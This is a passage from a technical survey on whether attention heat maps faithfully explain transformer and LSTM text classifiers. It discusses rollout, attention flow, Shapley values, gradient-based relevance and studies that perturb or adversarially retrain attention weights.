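Ranking by attention alone did not benefit in the same way. With the simplest version of task-scaling, the share of changed decisions, averaged over encoders and datasets, fell from 8.4% to 7.3% for one type of attention and from 5.4% to 4.3% for the other. For BERT, however, it rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. A possible reason for the general decline is that the coefficient of a word's vector is now $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, so the attention weight is only one of two factors. The gradient contains the other factor and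 can correct for it. After task-scaling, a heat map of plain attention may therefore be a worse explanation than before.

The method requires training a new classifier, which can be less accurate. Most F1 scores barely changed, but the second version lowered BERT's score on film-review sentences from 0.91 to 0.85 with one of the two types of attention. The additional number also doesn't reflect negation, because "dull" gets the same number in "a dull film" and "not a dull film". Any difference has to come from the attention weights and the encoder's vectors.

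### Classifiers whose evidence adds up exactly

Another option is to build a classifier whose class scores are sums of contributions by design. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, do this for medical records. Their model, CALM, encodes each section of a record separately and turns it into a vector $\ell_i$ with one number per class. For $M$ sections, the vector of class scores is

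$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i + b ,$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. No information passes between the sections, so $\ell_i$ is exactly what section $i$ contributed, with a sign and for each class.

Making the models additive usually reduced their performance only slightly. K and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from admission notes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model is better at picking out the patients who died. The largest language model they used scored 0.532 with ordinary training and 0.496 as an additive model. On a set of long discharge notes, the additive versions of all four models did slightly better than the ordinary ones.

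This works because a section about medical history has much the same meaning whatever the other sections contain, but a word's meaning often depends on the words around it. If each word were a separate component, "not" would have to shift the prediction for every text of a given length in the same direction. A classifier in which "not" makes "a dull film" more positive would also have to rate "not a superb film" above "a superb film". K and colleagues propose a version with additional terms for pairs of components, but if the components were words, a 100-word review would have 4,950 pairs.

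Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, let words interact and still get evidence that adds up. They replace the softmax in a small transformer with squared matches:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{|q_i \cdot k_j|^{2}}{\sum_{l}|q_i \cdot k_l|^{2}} .$$

The feed-forward networks multiply pairs of numbers instead of applying the usual nonlinear function, so the whole calculation consists of additions, multiplications and a few divisions. Each word enters the calculation with a strength $a_t$, where zero means the word is absent. If we hold the divisors at their values for the full text, the probability of a class is a polynomial in these strengths.

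Let $P_g$ be the probability of class $g$ and $b_g$ the share that the design assigns to the class without any information, about a third for three classes. With fixed divisors, the difference between the two is a polynomial $F_g(a)$. Tongloy and colleagues define a word's evidence by integrated gradients, raising all strengths together from zero to their actual values:

$$e_g(t) = a_t\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_g}{\partial a_t}(s\,a)\,ds, \qquad \sum_t e_g(t) = P_g - b_g .$$

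For most networks, a computer can only approximate such an integral, but here 100 sample points give the exact result because the integrand is a polynomial of known degree. The evidence can be positive or negative and refers to a particular class. It sums to $P_g - b_g$, up to rounding errors of about $10^{-13}$.

Tongloy and colleagues trained the model to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 77.45% of the test pairs, about the same as a softmax transformer of the same size (76.62%) and a model that does not use word order (77.79%). Accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence of how well the transformers relate words to one another. All these models are tiny compared with BERT, and it is unknown whether the design works at that scale.

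On 1,000 test pairs, deleting the word with the most evidence changed the answer in 44% of cases, compared with 31% for the word that received the most attention in the same model. In 53% of cases, there was at least one word whose deletion alone changed the answer, so the word with the most evidence was often decisive when any word was. Gradient times input, which does not add up exactly, reached 43% in the same model, so exactness does not explain the result. The exact evidence was better for identifying unimportant words. Deleting the five lowest-ranked words changed the answer in about 1% of cases, compared with 5.5% for gradient times input and 8.7% for attention.

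Exact evidence and deletion can disagree because exact evidence keeps the divisors fixed, while deleting a word makes the model recalculate them. In the running example, the exact contributions are +0.85 and −0.35, which sum to the output of 0.50. The deletion effects are +0.90 and −0.51. Both measures give the same ranking here, but they may not in other cases.

The model correctly answered that "men play hockey" and "aliens play" contradict each other. "Aliens" was the only word whose deletion changed this answer. Yet it ranked only fourth in the evidence, with a score of 0.055, the same as a full stop and far below the token that separates the sentences (0.180). Tongloy and colleagues suggest that "aliens" acts through its interaction with other words. Deleting it removes the whole interaction, whereas integrated gradients divide the credit for the interaction among all the words involved.

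## Does the score at a position still describe the word at that position?

When "not a dull film" enters a transformer, the vector at "dull" contains information about that token alone. By the last layer of BERT-base, eleven attention layers have added information from the other tokens. A heat map of last-layer attention from [CLS] still colours the word "dull", although the score applies to this mixed vector. An earlier layer may have moved information from "not" to the position of "dull", so that the vector there represents something like "not dull". A high score at that position would then be consistent with a positive classification, but a reader would attribute it to "dull" alone.

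### How much of the word is left

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, first tested whether they could identify the original token at a position from its vector in later layers. They ran 408 texts, averaging 58 tokens, through a BERT-base model that had not been trained as a classifier. For each layer, they trained a map from its vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the embedding in the same text that was closest to the map's output. With a linear map, this found the right token for 93% of positions in the last layer.

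However, BERT's encoding of the token changes across layers. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12. The test is also fairly easy, because the map only has to pick one token out of about 58, and the input embeddings include position vectors that it could use to identify the token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, since earlier work had found that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3.

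A token can be recognisable even if it makes up only a small part of a vector. Brunner and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly the later vector $e_j$ at position $j$ responds to a small change in each input embedding $x_i$, as a share of its response to all inputs:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_k \rVert} .$$

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
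|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

In the last layer, 10.7% of a vector's sensitivity is to the token at its own position, about six times the share each token would have if all 58 counted equally. But nearly 90% is to other tokens, and at three positions in ten, one of them affects the vector more than the token that a heat map would colour. Most of this outside influence comes from close neighbours, so a dark word in a last-layer map may often represent the phrase around it.

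These shares measure sensitivity, and a different measure shows slower mixing. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the result of each attention step into a vector for what came from other positions and a vector for what the position kept, through the residual connection and attention to itself. On average, the first vector made up 18.8% of the two vectors' combined length in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, a similar model. The attention weights alone would suggest 97.1% for BERT-base, because positions give very little attention to themselves.

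Small amounts of mixing add up across layers. If each of 12 layers replaced 18.8% of a vector and none of the original content came back, about 8% of the original would remain. That is close to Brunner and colleagues' 10.7%, but the two measures differ in the early layers, where sensitivity to other tokens rises much faster.

### Multiplying the layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of a position's content that comes from another position. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to [CLS] and sums the products over all paths, which is equivalent to multiplying the layers' attention matrices. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads in each layer first, as most users do, so any information lost in that average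 is also missing from the rollout scores.

Suppose a two-layer model reads three tokens: [CLS], written C, and two words, x and y. The table gives the attention weights averaged over heads.

| | to C | to x | to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, row of C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, row of x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, row of y | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, row of C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A last-layer heat map would show x as seven times as important as y. But in layer 1, 80% of the content at position x came from y. Three paths lead from y to C: through position C ($0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$), through position x ($0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$) and through position y ($0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$). They add up to 0.68, while the paths from x add up to 0.20, so y ranks above x when both layers are counted.

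Positions x and y have identical rows of attention weights in layer 1, so if attention were the whole calculation, both would hold the same blend after that layer. Layer 2 could then divide its weight between them in any way without changing the result.

But the residual connections also carry each position's old vector past the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema write the new vectors as $V + AV = (A + I)V$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. They rescale the rows to sum to 1, which gives

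$$\tilde{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I .$$

With these matrices, x again scores slightly higher than y, at 0.275 compared with 0.245. If attention has a share $a$ in each layer and the residual connection has a share $1 - a$, the scores are $0.9a - 0.7a^2$ for x and $0.3a + 0.38a^2$ for y.

| | C | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer alone | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Layers multiplied, $a = 1$ | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.680 |
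| Layers multiplied, $a = 0.5$ | 0.480 | 0.275 | 0.245 |
| Layers multiplied, $a = 0.2$ | 0.773 | 0.152 | 0.075 |

Y scores higher when $a$ is above 5/9 (about 0.56), so the answer depends on an assumption about the residual path that nobody can check from the attention weights.

Equal shares are a poor assumption for BERT because they imply that 48.6% of the result comes from other positions, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8%. A share of about 0.2 would fit better, and it makes x score twice as high as y. In this example, a realistic residual connection therefore brings the result closer to the last-layer map. A single share for the whole model is still crude, because the measured figure ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers.

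Several later methods replace the assumed share with measurements. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) estimates how much each input vector affects the output of each attention step, then sums over all paths, as rollout does. *GlobEnc* (2022) also accounts for the layer's second residual connection and normalisation, but leaves out the feed-forward network between them and the attention step. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) covers every component of the layer, including the feed-forward network. These methods need the model's vectors as well as its attention weights, so they lose some of the simplicity that made rollout popular.

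### When every row looks the same

Rollout has another problem in deep models. It multiplies many matrices whose rows sum to 1, which tends to make the rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two of them do not overlap. They showed that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. The [CLS] row then mostly reflects which tokens receive attention throughout the model, and little in it is specific to [CLS].

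In Biccari and colleagues' models, which predicted people's age from blood and clinical measurements, the coefficient fell with depth. They use rollout only to describe how attention spreads, and advise against reading it as a faithful explanation of the prediction.

The similarity between rows may also be an artefact of the method. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed rollout for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model. Averaged over 512 images, the coefficient was 0.0022, which would mean that all positions had almost the same mixture of the input. Yet the model's vectors for image patches are good enough to label objects pixel by pixel, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable. Averaging over images makes the rows more alike, so the figure for a single image may be higher. Even so, something that rollout leaves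 out must keep the positions distinct, whether the value vectors, the feed-forward networks, the normalisation or the true strength of the residual connections.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and [CLS] without exceeding any capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its capacity is its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. Paths may share a pipe, so their capacities can't just be added up, and finding the maximum takes an algorithm. The number of steps can grow with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length can mean 16 times as many steps.

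In the example with equal shares for attention and the residual connection, the layer-2 capacities from C are 0.6 to C, 0.35 to x and 0.05 to y. No two paths from the same word share a pipe in this small network, so the flow to x is $0.1 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.5$. The flow to y is also 0.5, because the capacity between word y and position x is 0.4, which is more than the 0.35 between position x and C. Flow therefore gives x and y equal scores, whereas rollout put x slightly ahead and last-layer attention put it far ahead.

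Flow tends to spread its scores over a group of tokens, whereas rollout is more selective. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For a phrase with the subject "article" and the distracting plural "systems", the model correctly chose the singular. Its raw attention was almost uniform above the third layer. Rollout and flow both gave high scores to "article", but also to "systems", which favors the wrong answer. Tracing attention to the input therefore still does not show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. In tests on this task, both methods agreed better with erasure than last-layer attention did, but Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because both make many simplifying assumptions.

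### What the Shapley result guarantees

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical argument for flow. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, comes from game theory. Players cooperate to earn a payoff, and $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ would earn alone. A player's Shapley value is the increase in the payoff when that player joins, averaged over all $n!$ orders in which $n$ players could join:

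$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big] ,$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in order $R$. This division has attractive properties. For example, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get the same value.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved two results, each of which depends on the game.

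If some token receives more attention than another, neither attention weights nor rollout scores can be Shapley values in a game where the payoff is the total attention among the tokens present and any weight on an absent token passes to the others. In this game, every token that attends to others adds exactly 1, the sum of its attention row, so all these tokens would need the same value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state the result for every possible game, but the proof needs this payoff. The result doesn't hold for every game, because any list of scores consists of Shapley values for a game in which each group earns the sum of its members' scores.

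The second result is that attention flows are Shapley values if all players are tokens in the same layer and a group's payoff is the total flow through its tokens. The proof uses a flow computed once for the whole network and assumes that blocking one token doesn't change the flow through the others.

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object that attention flows need not be Shapley values, because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. For example, tokens x and y could each have a flow of 0.5 alone but only 0.6 together, because they share capacity in layer 2. An algorithm that maximises the total may assign 0.5 to x and 0.1 to y, or the reverse. Two tokens with equal claims can thus get different amounts, which Shapley values do not allow. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate flow for each token and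 define a group's payoff as the sum of these flows. The flows are then Shapley values, but only trivially, as they acknowledge.

Even if we accept the second result, it divides up the total flow, not the class score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that the total flow reflects the model's confidence, though not whether its prediction is correct. But the flow depends only on the attention weights, so changing the final class matrix would change the confidence but not the flow. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the payoff, the quantity being divided, is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation.

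*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses payoffs closer to the decision. In one version, the payoff for a group of tokens is the sum of their Grad-SAM terms (attention times positive gradient) from the [CLS] row. Because this payoff is a sum, each token's Shapley value equals its own term, so calculating Shapley values adds nothing to the gradient-weighted score. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that such values are faithful only as far as the substitute payoff captures what the model does.

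### Adding the class to the calculation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, criticise plain averaging of attention across layers because it blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles. They call reducing an attention head to its attention weights "myopic". They also argue that attention rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens, gives the same map for every class, and adds up positive and negative contributions that should cancel.

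Their own method starts from the class to be explained:

1. Assign a relevance of 1 to that class's output and 0 to the others.
2. Pass the relevance backwards through the network. Each step divides it among its inputs according to their contributions and keeps the total constant. This gives a relevance $R$ for every attention weight in every head.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
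4. Multiply relevance by gradient, keep only positive values, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
5. Multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout, and read off the [CLS] row without the special tokens.

For layer $b$, the fourth step gives

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+} ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads and $+$ means that negative values become zero. The method still averages heads, but a head that has no effect on the class score adds almost nothing to the average. Discarding negative values hides counter-evidence, as it does in Grad-SAM.

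An experiment on images shows how much each component contributes. Chefer and colleagues compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects and measured the share of pixels on which the two agreed.

| Method | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 73.5% |
| Relevance × gradient, last layer only | 78.3% |
| Full method | 79.7% |

Most of the gain over raw attention came from relevance and gradients. Combining the layers added only 1.4 points. Agreement with human outlines measures plausibility, so the table can't show which map is most faithful.

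The product over layers may also do less than it appears to. Chefer and colleagues later published a simpler version known as GAE, which uses the attention weights in place of the relevance. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, expand its product. If $B_l$ is the gradient-weighted matrix of layer $l$, three layers give

$$(I+B_3)(I+B_2)(I+B_1) = I + (B_1+B_2+B_3) + (B_3B_2+B_3B_1+B_2B_1) + B_3B_2B_1 .$$

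Only the terms that multiply two or more matrices trace a token through an intermediate position. In a 12-layer image classifier, the average entry of these matrices was about 0.00002, so their products were negligible. When Cui and Fan removed image patches in order of importance, GAE and the plain sum $B_1 + B_2 + \dots$ gave nearly identical results.

In such a model, GAE therefore sums the gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] to each position across layers. It treats attention to a position in the last layer as attention to the input token at that position, which is the assumption rollout was meant to remove. The original method has the same form and may behave similarly, but Cui and Fan did not measure it.

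They also object that the entries of $B_l$ are contributions to the class score, so their products are in squared or cubed units. In a small linear model with three tokens, multiplying all the inputs by 10,000 leaves the tokens' relative contributions unchanged, but GAE's score for the third token goes from 6% above that of the second to 79% above it, because the products grow faster than the sum. Cui and Fan propose computing integrated gradients for the vectors entering each layer and adding up the results by position. That fixes the units, but it still credits a vector from a later layer to a single token, even though the vector mixes information from several.

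Methods that score the input itself avoid the problem caused by mixing. Erasure, LIME and integrated gradients computed from the input embeddings all measure a word's effect on the class score, whichever positions the information passes through.

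## Does the decision change when the attention weights change?

An experimenter can also change the attention weights while keeping the text the same, rather than changing the text as in an erasure test. If a heat map shows why a classifier called a review negative, very different weights should usually change the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different weights often did not change the output, which started a long dispute.

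Most experiments in this dispute used recurrent networks with a single attention step, much like Lin and colleagues' network but with one row of weights. The LSTM's vector $h_t$ for the word at position $t$ also contains information from the rest of the text. A linear layer calculates the class score from $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the word's attention weight. These networks have no heads to average and no layers to choose between, so the results do not transfer directly to averaged scores from BERT.

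### Shuffled weights and opposite heat maps

Jain and Wallace trained such networks on seven two-class tasks, and on question answering and inference between sentences. They first ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One ranked words by the size of the gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and the other by how much the output changed when the word was removed (leave-one-out). The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Each range covers the values for the two predicted classes.

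| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

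Low agreement does not prove that attention is wrong, since neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth for word importance. A long text also has many irrelevant words, and their ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace answer that this noise should affect all comparisons equally, yet gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention agrees with the gradient much better for the models in the last column, where each word's vector contains nothing from other words. This suggests that mixing information between words is one cause of the low agreement.

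Next, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times, leaving the vectors $h_t$ unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, "waste" had a high weight and the probability of a positive verdict was 0.01. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had held most of the weight.

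Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to this maximum. In the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the verdict, so a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading.

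The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, a few words in the record were nearly conclusive, and moving attention weight away from them changed the output.

### What other weights can and cannot prove

The one-layer classifier of "not a dull film" shows why such a search succeeds so easily. Its value vectors have an effect of −1 for "dull" in both heads, +1 for "not" in head 1, +8 for "not" in head 2 and zero for everything else. The table gives alternative weights that produce exactly the same output. (A softmax cannot produce exact zeros, but it can come as close as we like.)

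| | not | dull | film | Other three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, alternative | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Head 2, alternative | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0 |
| Mean, alternative | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Mean, original | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

Head 1 still outputs −0.50 and head 2 still outputs +1.50, so the total stays at +0.50. But the darkest word is now "film", which contributes nothing. The other words' contributions change only slightly, from +0.85 to +0.75 for "not" and from −0.35 to −0.25 for "dull".

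Different heat maps can therefore produce the same output, but the original weights did affect the result. If all of head 2's weight moved to "dull", the total would fall to −0.75 and the verdict would become negative. A search for weight changes that leave the output unchanged will find them, even though other changes would alter it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, similarly object that a two-class model reduces all its attention weights (179 for an average IMDB review) to a single number, so many combinations of weights must give the same result. They also object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and ran a separate search for every text, so there may be no trained model that produces the weights the search found. They conclude that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of another explanation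 does not make it false.

This defence works better for plausible explanations than for faithful ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if an explanation has to show how inputs lead to outputs, it is reasonable to ask whether very different weights give the same prediction.

Results from shuffling are harder to dismiss than results from the search, because random shuffles aren't chosen to preserve the output. If most shuffles leave the output unchanged, the output depends little on which positions receive the weight. That may be because attention is unimportant, or because most positions contain similar evidence.

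### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Their classifiers, which had five or ten classes, sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models attended directly to all words. Others attended to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these the tests changed only the sentence weights.

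In the sentence-based models with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the highest attention weight with removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision, although the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the top sentence. The attention weights were therefore informative, but the decision rarely depended on the top sentence.

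The decision may stay the same only because the text contains redundant evidence, such as the two adjectives in "a superb, brilliant film" or several sentences that mention sport in a question about sport.

To allow for such redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed weights from highest to lowest until the decision changed. In the word-based recurrent models, this often meant removing a large share of the weights, even though the texts usually had hundreds of tokens. A few dark words in a heat map would therefore be a poor guide to what the decision depended on. Removing a smaller set of weights was often enough to change the decision. In every model with an encoder, removing weights in order of their gradients often required fewer removals than removing them in order of size, and the texts where it did outnumbered those where the reverse was true by at least 1.6 to 1. Serrano and Smith left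 out texts whose decision never changed, so the results describe only decisions that removing weights could change.

Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder was a convolutional network that mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked words at least as well as gradients did. This fits the higher correlations Jain and Wallace found for models without an LSTM.

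Setting the weight of "not" to zero after an LSTM has processed "not a dull film" does not remove "not" from the calculation, because the vector at "dull" may already contain the negation. The test therefore measures only whether the classifier can do without the vector at that position. Measuring whether it can do without the word requires deleting the word from the text.

### Training models with different weights

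Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted to know whether a properly trained model could have very different weights. They used the LSTM design and six of the two-class datasets from Jain and Wallace's study.

They first trained models with equal weights for all positions. They then trained adversaries: models rewarded for matching the original model's outputs while making their attention weights as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, an adversary has one set of parameters that must work for all texts. For prediction scores $\hat{y}$ and attention weights $\alpha$, with $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original, the training loss is

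$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b) .$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted class probabilities, KL measures how far one set of weights differs from another, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. The table gives F1 scores and the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of the best adversary for which that mean is above 0.4.

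| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

Equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets as unsuitable for the debate. They argue that we can learn little about attention as an explanation by testing it on a task that does not need attention.

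A model can rely on attention even when its task does not require it. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) replaced the attention weights in already trained models with equal ones. F1 fell by 10.0 points on IMDB and 9.8 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 2.3 and 0.8 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the whole model with equal weights. The two studies used almost the same design, so most of the difference probably comes from the retraining, which lets a network learn to classify without useful attention weights.

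The adversarial models show that, as Jain and Wallace argued, a trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that searching for alternative weights separately for each text had greatly exaggerated how much the weights can change without much effect on the predictions. On most datasets, the adversaries' predictions moved further from the original model's as their weights became more different. On SST, however, the weights could change with almost no effect on the predictions.

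Attention weights vary somewhat even without an adversarial search. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting values, the weights stayed similar on SST but varied a lot for records without diabetes. The large differences that the search found for those records are therefore less remarkable. This variation also means that retraining a classifier may change its heat maps.

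In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed weights for combining the results. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
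| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights on SST and IMDB. Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on words that are informative about the label, which is evidence that the weights are not arbitrary.

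But the simple network is a different classifier, so its improvement from a high weight on "superb" does not show that the LSTM based its own decision on that word. The adversary's weights may also accurately describe the adversary even though they give poor results in the simple network. The adversary's LSTM can move the evidence to the position of an uninformative word and attend to it there, while the simple network receives only the uninformative word at that position.

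### Keeping each vector close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder explain why shuffling can have so little effect. The final layer is linear and the weights sum to 1, so the class score is a weighted average of scores for the individual positions:

$$W\sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b) .$$

If every position has about the same score, any attention weights give about the same result. In one SST sentence, most positions alone, including those of neutral words, would have given nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, because the LSTM had spread information about the sentiment across the text. On AG News, the average probability for a single position was 0.887, although neutral words should be near 0.5.

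Training for classification gives the LSTM no reason to preserve information about each word at its own position. Tutek and Šnajder therefore added a penalty, called tying, for the distance between each vector $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its word:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows F1 scores in percent and how many points they fell when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights.

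| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fall after shuffling | With tying | Fall after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying made the decisions depend much more on which positions received the weight, and it reduced F1 by at most 1.2 points. It also lowered the average probability for a single position on AG News to 0.615.

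Sensitivity to shuffling is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful heat map. When the one-layer classifier reads "not a dull film", its verdict depends strongly on the weights, yet the darkest word in the heat map is evidence against that verdict. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their method is not foolproof. They also define faithful weights partly by whether a human reader would find the highlighted words relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility.

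Without tying, stacking more LSTM layers made the decisions less sensitive to shuffling. On IMDB, the fall after shuffling was 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary. They also trained the LSTM to predict masked words alongside its main task, which raised the one-layer fall to 26.5 points. BERT learns to predict masked words before it becomes a classifier, but standard fine-tuning drops that task, so there is less to keep its vectors close to their words afterwards.

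### When different weights give the same head output

So far, the alternative weights only had to preserve the final prediction. Brunner and colleagues set a stricter requirement for transformers. They asked whether different weights can give exactly the same head output, which would leave all later computation in the model unchanged.

Write one row of a head's weights as a vector $a$ with $T$ entries, and let $V$ be the matrix whose $T$ rows are the value vectors, each of length $d_v$. The head's output is $aV$. A change $\tilde{a}$ to the weights has no effect on the output if $\tilde{a}V = 0$, and the new weights still sum to 1 if the entries of $\tilde{a}$ sum to 0. Together, these are $d_v + 1$ linear equations for $T$ unknowns, so the solutions have at least

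$$T - d_v - 1$$

free dimensions. The new weights must also stay positive. Since a softmax makes every original weight positive, this always holds for small enough changes.

In BERT-base, $d_v$ is 64, so Brunner and colleagues' argument guarantees alternative weights for texts of 66 tokens or more. A text of 128 tokens has at least 63 free dimensions. However, the alternatives may differ only slightly from the original weights, because a change that lowers a weight already near zero has to be tiny.

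For the six tokens of "not a dull film", changing the attention weights in a real BERT head normally changes the head's output, which consists of 64 numbers. But many different sets of weights could still give the same class score, because that score is a single number.

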